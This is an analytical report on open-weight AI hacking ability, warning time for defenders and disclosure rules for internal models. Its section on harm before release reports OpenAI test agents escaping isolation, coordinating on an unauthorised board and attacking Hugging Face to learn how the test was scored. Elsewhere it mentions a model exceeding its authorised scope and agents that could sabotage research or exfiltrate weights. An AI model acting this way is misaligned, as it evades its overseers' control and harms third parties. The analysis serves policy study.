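If refusals can be removed for a few thousand dollars, a developer that wants to publish weights safely has to limit what the model can do. One way is to filter the training data. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said that it had removed material related to hacking while keeping general programming skills. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed this material from both the text used in a middle stage of training and the practice tasks used later.

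Moonshot also trained a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express reported that this unfiltered version scored 90.5% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 81.0% for K3.1 Pro. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures.

The filtering doubled the share of failures, from 9.5% to 19%. That may matter to a misuser who gets only one attempt. But if failures were independent, one extra attempt would more than offset the filtering. Someone who tried twice with K3.1 Pro would succeed at least once 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²), compared with 90.5% for one try with the unfiltered version. Filtering would be a bigger obstacle if K3.1 Pro fails the same tasks every time, which seems likely for at least some of them. The test may also understate the effect, since both scores are high and a harder test could separate the two versions further.

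Filtering slowed the growth of hacking ability in Moonshot's models, but K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than its predecessor. A misuser who switches from the old model to the new one therefore gains some hacking ability. This is hard to avoid when a developer keeps a model's general programming skills, because finding a flaw in code is close to ordinary debugging.

Moonshot also said it does not want its open weights to push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express. If "absolute frontier" means the best model of any kind, this is a weak promise, because an open-weight model that exactly matched the best closed model would keep it and leave defenders with no lead. OpenAI set a stricter test for gpt-oss by asking whether it went beyond other open-weight models. Moonshot's aim would still rule out publishing an ability that no closed model had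 shown first, which would give defenders no warning.

A misuser might also train the missing skill back in, so it matters how much further training that takes. In the best direct test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and did so more than ten times better than models given protections after training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, so a misuser who has the right documents may still get help from them.

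These models were far smaller than K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot puts in its 3-trillion-parameter class. They also lacked knowledge of a fairly separate subject, whereas the skill K3.1 Pro lacks overlaps with one it kept. There seems to be no public test of how much training would restore the lost 9.5 points. It would probably take less than the biology result suggests, because a model that already solves 81% of the tasks has many successes to learn from. Retraining a model of that size is expensive, but as with removing refusals, only one person has to do it and share the result.

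Z.ai relied less on lasting measures. KrASIA reports that the company planned to use the two-week delay before GLM-5.3's public release partly to strengthen the model's safeguards. If that work included refusal training, its effect was removed in the altered copies that appeared soon after launch.

### Who can run a model this large

One objection is that few misusers own the hardware to run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. GLM-5.3 has 743 billion, according to KrASIA. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 743 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in fast memory. A common data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model has to be spread over many chips.

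Misusers can rent chips, however. Anthropic's figures for altering GLM-5.3 ($4,400 for about 2,200 hours on one chip) imply a price of about $2 an hour. The table uses this price and adds a fifth to the size of the weights to allow for working memory. It also shows the cost with each weight compressed to half a byte, which usually makes a model slightly less accurate. The chip counts are rough minimums for one user.

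| Model | Parameters | Chips at one byte | Rent per hour | Chips at half a byte | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 2 | $4 | 1 | $2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 5 | $10 | 3 | $6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion | 12 | $24 | 6 | $12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 trillion | 45 | $90 | 23 | $46 |

Real set-ups often need more hardware. Renting the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost $128 an hour, at $2 each. Buying them would cost far more than renting them for a few days, and delivery may take months.

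The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai published under a licence that allows almost any use, lowers the cost further. It took eight hours on Anthropic's exploit, which would cost about $80 on five rented chips. That is four times the $20.40 that Anthropic calculated from Z.ai's prices, because Z.ai shares its chips among many customers, while a lone user pays for them even when they are partly idle. Getting the lower price means using Z.ai's own service, where the company can see the requests and close the account.

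Renting chips also leaves a trace, because the provider has a payment record and may check identities. It normally doesn't read what its customers' models produce, though. Some misusers would pay with stolen accounts, as the members of Storm-2139 did to reach closed models. Others could use an altered model that someone else already runs, so they would need no hardware.

Running the full GLM-5.3 on a dozen chips would cost about $580 a day, or $17,000 a month, which is a real obstacle for a teenager but a minor one for a gang. The skill to set it up across that many chips may be harder to get than the money, and a misuser who lacks it will have to wait for simpler tools or smaller models. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak in the best-defended closed models would cost at least $14,000. The open model is therefore not always cheaper to misuse, but its developer cannot cut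 off a misuser's access.

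## Do unreleased internal models make the real lead longer?

A closed developer has a model for some time before selling access to it. Published lags leave that time out because they are measured from one release to another. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* claims that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each existed inside their companies for months before release. The exact length is hard to establish because nearly everything outsiders know comes from company statements, leaks or incidents.

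### How long developers hold a model

The best-known case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI had finished the main training run about seven months earlier, according to Buck's post *How useful is the information you get* on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts that OpenAI reported spending six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes. Both figures come from OpenAI's own account. Microsoft later confirmed that its Bing chatbot had run on GPT-4 since February, so some people were using the model a month before its release without knowing it.

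The head start was probably shorter than seven months. A model keeps improving after its main training run, so GPT-4 may have passed a given test only partway through the delay.

OpenAI's o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before it answers, appears to have had an even longer delay before release. Buck counts ten months, because a project called Q* existed by November 2023 and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. But a leaked project name is evidence only of when the idea existed, and the November model may have been much weaker than o1. Executives' remarks can be just as imprecise. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. The delay was two to five months if he meant the first and six to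 nine if he meant the second.

Buck thinks delays have since become shorter, because competition pushes companies to release a model soon after training and testing it. He guesses that everything an employee of a leading company knows, including what the next model can do, is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

The evidence for 2026 mostly gives only a minimum for how long models existed before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in 2026, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them, which shows a delay but not its length. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) found that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to OpenAI's GPT-5 before release was between two and three weeks, so some version of the model existed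 at least that early. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, and the company began releasing the model on 3 September, so it existed at least 27 days before release.

Two other OpenAI models had no release date, so the time between their development and release can't be measured. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but at the end of September Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In October, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same model was behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, so OpenAI had it by September at the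 latest. Outsiders knew of this model through its work, and many of the proofs came in a form that a computer can check.

An average over released models leaves out unreleased ones, so it is likely to understate how long developers keep their strongest models internal. It would also miss any model that a company never mentions.

### Correcting the public lag

Suppose a closed developer's model first passes a test in month 0, and the developer releases it in month 4. An open-weight developer's model passes the same test in month 8.5, and the weights come out half a month later, in month 9. The public lag is 5 months (9 − 4), but the open developer reached the capability 8.5 months after the closed one. In general,

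real lead = public lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay,

which here gives 5 + 4 − 0.5 = 8.5 months.

Makers of open-weight models also hold their models for a while, so ignoring the last term would overstate the lead. Z.ai waited two weeks between launching GLM-5.3 and publishing its weights, and Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days first. Both companies must have had the models before launch, so their full delays were longer, though nobody outside seems to know by how much. The delays could also grow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases and that Meta planned to offer open versions of its next models only "eventually". If the open developer in the example had passed the test in month 5 and sold access for four months before publishing in month 9, the real lead would be 5 + 4 − 4 =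 5 months, the same as the public lag.

The subtraction is right for comparing developers, but it would be wrong for estimating the warning time before a misuser who is waiting for weights can use the capability. That person gets the weights in month 9, whichever month the open developer first had the capability. So the most warning possible is 9 months from the closed developer's first success, plus the time the misuser needs to set the model up. The warning is shorter if the open developer sells access before publishing the weights and its safeguards are weak, because the misuser can then use the service.

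The closed developer's delay is the largest source of uncertainty in the result. Epoch AI found a published lag of four months for general ability. If the open developer's delay is half a month, the real lead is 4.5 months when the closed developer's delay is one month, and 10.5 months when it is seven months, as with GPT-4.

### Does holding a model back slow the followers?

The formula describes a lead after the fact. Whether a closed developer can lengthen its lead by delaying a release depends on how its followers make progress. If they learn mainly from released models, especially through distillation (training on another model's answers), they start catching up at the release, so a later release delays them. If they advance mainly through their own research, the release date makes no difference to them.

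Suppose the closed developer in the example waits two more months, until month 6.

| Case | Closed release | Open weights | Public lag | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | month 4 | month 9 | 5 months | 8.5 months |
| Two more months, followers learn from the release | month 6 | month 11 | 5 months | 10.5 months |
| Two more months, followers advance independently | month 6 | month 9 | 3 months | 8.5 months |

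Waiting two months to release a model delays misusers by two months if followers depend on the release. Otherwise, it only takes two months of use away from defenders who rely on the public model. The public lag would then shrink, making it look as if open developers were catching up when only the closed developer's release date had changed.

There is a fair amount of evidence for distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less, which is the gap between many Chinese and open-weight developers and the leaders. Distillation needs a modest amount of text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its exchanges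 with Claude. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a cycle in which a leading developer releases an advance, and others reverse-engineer it, copy it and close the gap.

One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to keep their largest models unreleased, partly because of distillation, and to sell cheaper models distilled from them.

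Kimi K3 may show that distillation can't pass on skills that the original model's safeguards block. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The article suggests that this would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at building exploits, since Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking answers and few would have ended up in Moonshot's training data. However, Fable 5 was public for only three days in June and again from 1 July, and Kimi K3's hosted service opened no later than 20 July. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers for a late stage of training, but hardly for all of it. It may have used older Claude models for longer.

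GLM-5.3's hacking ability is harder to explain by copying. It nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but Anthropic had never made that model generally available, and Fable 5, the public model closest to it, blocks such requests. Z.ai may still have distilled general programming skill from public models and obtained some exploits through jailbreaks, but it probably did much of the hacking training itself, since exploits are easy to check automatically.

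Epoch AI's newsletter also gives reasons to expect followers to make progress independently. Training a model to reason across many kinds of task usually requires a lot of trial and error by the model itself. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would probably not do if they could simply copy. A new training run also takes perhaps three months, even for a developer that understands a rival's method on the day of release. If followers had started from nothing at each release, public lags of about four months would leave them very little time for anything else, though they could go faster by distilling into a model they already had.

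Releases can also help followers without distillation. Once a developer shows that something is possible, others put more effort into it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. Followers could get this help from an announcement alone, so a developer that warns the public about an unreleased model also tells its rivals what to work on.

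Holding a model back probably delays followers by less than the full wait. The delay should be longer for general ability, which followers can copy from ordinary answers, and shorter for exploit-building, where safeguards already block the answers and followers can train on their own attempts. Buck adds that if distillation accounts for part of open developers' scores, benchmark comparisons understate how far behind their own methods are. In that case, the lag could also grow if they could no longer distill.

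Closed developers may have more reason to withhold models in future. Half of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. A company whose unreleased models speed up its own research could pull ahead, and Buck argues that it would then feel less pressure to release anything. *Model access for third-parties*, written in mid-2026, guesses that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months, partly because governments will take a larger role in release decisions. If progress accelerated, a three-month lag would also mean a larger gap in ability. These forecasts come from people who follow the companies closely, but they conflict with Buck's observation that delays had recently been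 short.

### When a hidden lead gives warning

Hospitals and software makers get no warning from a lead that nobody outside the developer knows about. In the example, the closed developer succeeds in month 0, releases in month 4, and open weights follow in month 9. The real lead is 8.5 months whatever the developer discloses, but the warning time depends on when defenders learn of the capability. If the developer says nothing before release, they have 5 months of warning. If it announces its test results in month 1, they have 8. If it never releases or mentions the model, they learn of the capability from the open-weight release in month 9 and have no warning.

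Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview roughly matched the second case. Buck notes that the company published test results about a month after it began using the model internally.

A secret model can still protect people if its developer uses it to find flaws in widely used software and reports them to the maintainers, who can fix them without knowing how they were found. But this protects only the software that one company chooses to examine. It also doesn't help organisations that are slow to install fixes. They need time to hire staff or replace old systems, and they will do so only if someone tells them why.

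A few outsiders sometimes know about a model before its release, but the evaluators who test it usually work under confidentiality agreements, and the public reads their findings later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, dates its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. A METR employee, commenting under *Model access for third-parties*, guessed that METR would normally wait for a model's release before publicly complaining about poor access, but would tell the government if it could not rule out an imminent catastrophe. This could give a government early warning, but most of those who have to prepare would still find out on release day.

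How much warning an announcement gives also depends on which capabilities it covers. Mathematicians could learn a great deal about OpenAI's unreleased model from its manuscripts, but a power grid operator could learn only that OpenAI had a stronger model than the ones on sale, and that model may or may not be better at hacking.

### What developers have to disclose

Three sets of rules cover internal models to some degree, but none clearly requires a developer to tell the public that an unreleased model has reached a dangerous capability.

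California's SB 53 (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a general framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal models from an earlier draft's public disclosure duties and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

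A developer must publish a report on a specific model only when it "deploys" the model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party for use. Access primarily for evaluating the model doesn't count. Giving a model to vetted defenders for their own security work apparently would count, so the report on a model like Mythos Preview would be due by the date those defenders get access, well before any general release. The developer never has to publish a report on a model that stays inside the company.

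SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. A state could therefore steal an unreleased model's weights without the developer having to report it, even if the developer noticed immediately.

New York lawmakers copied much of this in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027 and includes the same narrow definition. It is a little more useful for warning because developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and the state has to agree to any schedule for the internal risk summaries other than every three months. The New York office may also share those summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows this for incident and whistleblower reports but restricts the internal summaries to staff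 with a specific need to know. New York's summaries are also exempt from public disclosure. Large developers must file a statement about their owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to list their models.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office a report on each risky model before they place it on the market, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. Measure 7.1 of the Code requires the report to describe how the developer has used the model, including for developing other models. A regulator can therefore learn about a model's internal use, but mostly once the developer is about to release it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that the main document for systems that stay internal is the company's high-level safety framework. The paper also reads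 the AI Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for scientific research. The duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, and the deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. The EU rules may therefore be better at revealing harm from an internal model than at revealing that the model exists.

Kwon and Casper point out that regulators need information to oversee internal models, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. At nuclear plants, by contrast, American inspectors work on site. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should reveal about internal use. They suggest that companies report benchmark results for their internal models at each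 major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and describe how these models differ from the public ones, including sudden jumps in fields such as hacking. These descriptions would add the most warning time, since they would tell defenders what is coming. Charnock and colleagues concede that publishing some details could push competitors to speed up, and would share the sensitive ones only with regulators or trusted outsiders.

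*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal models, proposes that companies be open with the government about these models in return for energy and better security. This would help officials, but it might not help people the officials don't inform.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, might learn of a capability earliest. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to accept them and committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same, as the news agency ANI reported. The value of these promises as warning depends on what the evaluators may say and to whom. Similar work had already begun. Charnock and colleagues describe a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of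 loss of control* lists risk assessment exercises in February to March and August to October 2026, and proposes to analyse whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm undetected. Whether a misuser will soon have a new hacking ability is a different question, but someone inside the company could investigate both.

### Harm before release

An internal model can also cause harm itself. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that AI agents used inside a company could sabotage research or copy their own weights to outside machines, and that pre-release tests would not catch this. Kwon and Casper add that companies often use internal "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or start training runs.

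The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 was a case of this kind. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR later investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

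The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably done it, and it then moved to contain them. The research model behind the attack existed only inside OpenAI, so Hugging Face had no public release or test result to prepare for, and its warning window for that model's abilities was zero.

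It is unclear whether SB 53 would have required a report on the intrusion. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below the billion dollars in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The remaining ground for a report is that a model deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents were in a test, but it was a test of hacking, so it is arguable whether that exclusion applies.

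Some people who worry about AI catastrophes think early public release is safer than a long period of secrecy. When the public can use a model, and especially when anyone can download it, someone soon tries the worst things it can do. If the model is still fairly weak, the harm is small, and governments and companies can react before stronger models arrive. A model used only by employees and in test environments may become very dangerous before anyone sees what it can do. On this view, open-weight models a few months behind the frontier are useful because they reveal problems while they are still manageable.

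The intrusion gives this argument some support, because it exposed an ability that outsiders could not otherwise have seen. But the argument depends on misuse starting small and people noticing it quickly. Hacking victims often don't notice quickly, and the first serious misuse of a model in biology might not be small. The argument also supports release through a monitored service better than it supports publishing weights. Anthropic could detect and stop the GTG-1002 campaign, but nobody monitors what people do with downloaded weights. Small misuses also warn people mainly about the next model, since victims of the current one learn of the danger as they are harmed.

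## How long was the warning for AI that can build software exploits?

Outsiders can date the spread of exploit-building more precisely than that of any other dangerous AI capability. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, named the organisations that would get access and explained why it would not release the model more widely. On 28 August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model of similar ability.

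The capability is turning a software flaw into a working attack, which is narrower than skill at hacking. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the most worrying finding from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview was that the model could turn a flaw into a foothold in the program and then combine several footholds into a complete attack. Earlier models could often trigger a flaw, which proves that it exists but gives an attacker little. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Only one other model managed it, on two flaws, and it needed special software built around it. On ExploitGym, a larger test with 898 flaws, Mythos Preview broke in through the intended flaw on 157 within a two-hour limit, while Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model in February, did so on 15. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself,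 though ExploitBench's developers checked its results and transcripts.

### From a private model to a public file

The least certain date is when Mythos Preview first existed inside Anthropic. A Russian news article, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*, reports Dario Amodei as saying that the company had planned a release for February 2026 and delayed it four months to build safeguards. This doesn't prove that the model was ready in February, because a company can set a release date before a model is finished. In its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it had been finding flaws with the model "over the past few weeks". Buck's estimate of about a month between internal use and publication points to early March. Whether the month was February or March, Anthropic had the capability about six months before anyone could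 download a model that had it.

The vetted date is also a little earlier than 7 April, because many of Anthropic's partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The public date is 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a stronger successor with safeguards.

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights and gave access only to selected security partners. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company's reason was that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and it wanted to harden the model first. Z.ai opened its paid API to everyone on 19 August, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *智譜GLM-5.3 API正式上線 下周開源權重、定價同上一代*. The company released the weights nine days later.

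| Event | Date in 2026 | Days from Anthropic's announcement | Days until GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original release date for Mythos, as reported | February | 38 to 65 before | 181 to 208 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and its vetted partners | 7 April | 0 | 143 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 9 June | 63 | 80 |
| Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 70 | 73 |
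| Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 and gives it to security partners | 14 August | 129 | 14 |
| Z.ai opens GLM-5.3 to paying customers | 19 August | 134 | 9 |
| Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 143 | 0 |

### Which interval each party would call the warning

Anthropic describes the project as a head start for trusted defenders before malicious actors had similar models. By that definition, the warning lasted 143 days. A partner that started three weeks before the announcement had 164 days.

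A software company outside the project learned of the capability on the same day in April but couldn't use it. It first got access through Fable 5, 80 days before the open weights were released, and Anthropic had to take Fable 5 offline for 19 of those days. The other 61 days were of limited use for security work because Anthropic didn't relax Fable 5's broad blocks until September, after GLM-5.3 was available for download. The company therefore had 143 days' notice, in which it could speed up its updates, but perhaps no days with a model it could use for the security work it needed.

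Comparing public releases gives a warning time of 80 days. Open developers did not catch up with Fable 5 in that time, because GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview rather than the stronger model behind Fable 5. As far as public tests show, the window for the stronger model's level of skill was still open on 30 October, 143 days after Fable 5's release. The whole window for Mythos Preview's level also lasted 143 days.

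For a misuser who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, the capability arrived on 28 August, or as soon afterwards as they could set the model up. KIberblick gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes of memory, so they would probably have to rent hardware, which might take days. But some misusers may not have needed the weights. In the autumn, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers to build exploits, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or stopped the work. If Z.ai's service was equally permissive when it opened, a misuser who didn't mind leaving a record could have started nine days earlier, on 19 August. A skilled group might have waited even less if it defeated Fable 5's safeguards in June, but there is no public evidence that anyone obtained complete exploits that way.

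Defenders had less time than forecasts predicted. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues wrote that models at Mythos Preview's level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. The open weights came out 98 days later. A hospital that had planned to be ready by the early end of that range, in late November, would have been 86 days late. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that Amodei gave the same range in May. Anthropic had better information about the capability than almost anyone, but it couldn't see what Z.ai was training.

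### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Some commentators thought the warning period had ended in June, just after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Sivesind's article carried the headline that the model had "Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding". If so, the warning for bug-finding was 70 days, about half as long as for exploit-building.

The evidence for that claim is thin. The figures come mainly from Semgrep, a company that makes tools for checking code. It tested whether models could spot a common mistake in web applications, in which a user can open someone else's records because the program doesn't check who is asking. Semgrep scored the models with the F1 measure,

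F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the model's reports that are real flaws and *R* is the share of the real flaws that it reports. GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, while Claude Code scored 32 to 37%. Mythos Preview wasn't part of the comparison. Sivesind notes that nobody had fully verified Z.ai's broader claims of parity, partly because outside researchers often couldn't get access to Mythos.

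Choosing this easier skill also moves the start of the window earlier, though nobody seems to have fixed a date. Claude Code was already on sale, so defenders could learn that AI could find ordinary flaws before Mythos Preview was announced. The 70-day figure would be right only if GLM-5.2 had matched something that Mythos Preview introduced. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) emphasized price instead, since GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the closed models it rivalled. For a criminal with little money, the lower price may be a better description of what changed in June.

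Z.ai later reported 77.2% for GLM-5.2 on CyberGym, against 84.5% for GLM-5.3, but these scores measure how well a model reproduces known flaws, which is easier than finding new ones. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the CyberGym paper's own search for new flaws, which produced 759 crashes. People had to sort through these by hand, and only 9, or one in 84, were confirmed as previously unknown flaws. A model that produces many suspected flaws therefore gives both attackers and defenders a lot of checking to do.

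Exploit-building improved much more between the two models. In Z.ai's tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the number of ExploitGym tasks completed within two hours rose from 29 to 105. Other open models were still far behind. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time on Anthropic's test of taking control of a program, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. GLM-5.3 seems to have been the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview.

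The open model nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but it solved only 105 tasks on ExploitGym, two thirds of Mythos Preview's 157. That fraction is approximate because different testers ran the two models. If the capability means solving 157 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, it hadn't arrived in open weights by 28 August, and the window was longer than 143 days.

The speed of the jump matters for anyone who wants to use tests of open models as an early warning. In July, the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 couldn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench flaw. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 a few weeks later, when a defender relying on that result could reasonably have thought there was still plenty of time. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company trained GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, including some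 that rewarded it for finding security flaws, instead of training a new model from scratch. Z.ai says the model's ability to exploit flaws grew faster than the company expected. The release of GLM-5.2 and the presentation of GLM-5.3 were 59 days apart, so an evaluator's finding that open models lack a skill may be out of date within two months.

### How defenders used the time

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving vetted defenders access to Mythos Preview. It began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Sivesind says the programme later grew to about 200 organisations.

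The model soon found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, even though testing tools had run that line of code five million times. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to Sivesind, Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in an early version of the Firefox browser.

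Finding a flaw protects people only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it, and there is much less information about these steps. Anthropic said in April that maintainers had already fixed the flaws it described in detail, and it promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and the fixes it could disclose. The only overall figure seems to come from a blog, Intelligibberish, whose *AI Security Roundup* (2026) puts the share of flaws fixed after the first month below 1%, which would be fewer than 100 of the 10,000.

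A blog's summary is weak evidence for such an important number. One month is also early, since finders commonly give maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw. But even if the true share of repaired flaws was ten times higher, nine out of ten were still open after one month. Repairing all 10,000 by 28 August would have required about 70 repairs a day from the announcement, and volunteers maintain some of the affected software. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sivesind that many organisations were already finding flaws faster than they could repair them before AI sped up discovery. Each team still has to work out whether a flaw affects its systems, then test the change and install it safely.

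Far more flaws were therefore probably found than fixed during the 143 days. The programme was still useful, because partners could start with the worst flaws, and maintainers are better off knowing about a flaw. If Anthropic had released the model in February without strong safeguards, attackers could have started the same search on the same day. But a count of 10,000 flaws found is weak evidence of how much safer software was when the window closed.

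Z.ai's delay was a much smaller version of the same idea. Its security partners had GLM-5.3 to themselves for at most five days before the paid service opened, and the public waited 14 days for the weights. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for free. According to Axios, it said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. That total covers all of Z.ai's models, so many of the flaws must have been found before the delay. Two weeks is enough to warn maintainers about known flaws, and perhaps to ship some urgent repairs, but a hospital would struggle to change much in that time. On 17 August, 11 days before the weights came out, Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman is president of OpenAI,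 which competes with Z.ai.

### Turning repairs into exploits

Fixes can also help attackers. Developers of open-source programs usually publish a fix in the code before they ship the new version to users. Anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. The time between publishing the fix and shipping it, called the patch gap, used to be fairly safe because building an exploit from a fix took an expert and a lot of time.

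In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 had changed that. They tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, the model could use only what was public on the release date. It had up to 48 hours to produce a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything.

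GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing. Firefox now releases an update about once a week. An attacker who started on the release date and needed the full 48 hours would have a working exploit for roughly five days before the next version, or six and a half days if the attempt took 12 hours. People who install updates late would be exposed for longer.

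Some details make the result less alarming. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, or nearly $17,000 for each of the six versions, mostly to build a realistic offline environment and run earlier experiments. The team also had expertise that an unsophisticated hacker lacks. However, one person could do this preparation and share it, and the $1,000 figure would then apply to everyone else. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a separate unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it in the version released on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder.

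GLM-5.3 also failed against Google Chrome, although the team spent about $100,000 on the attempts. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They expected Moonshot to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and its early scores suggested it might be better at this work.

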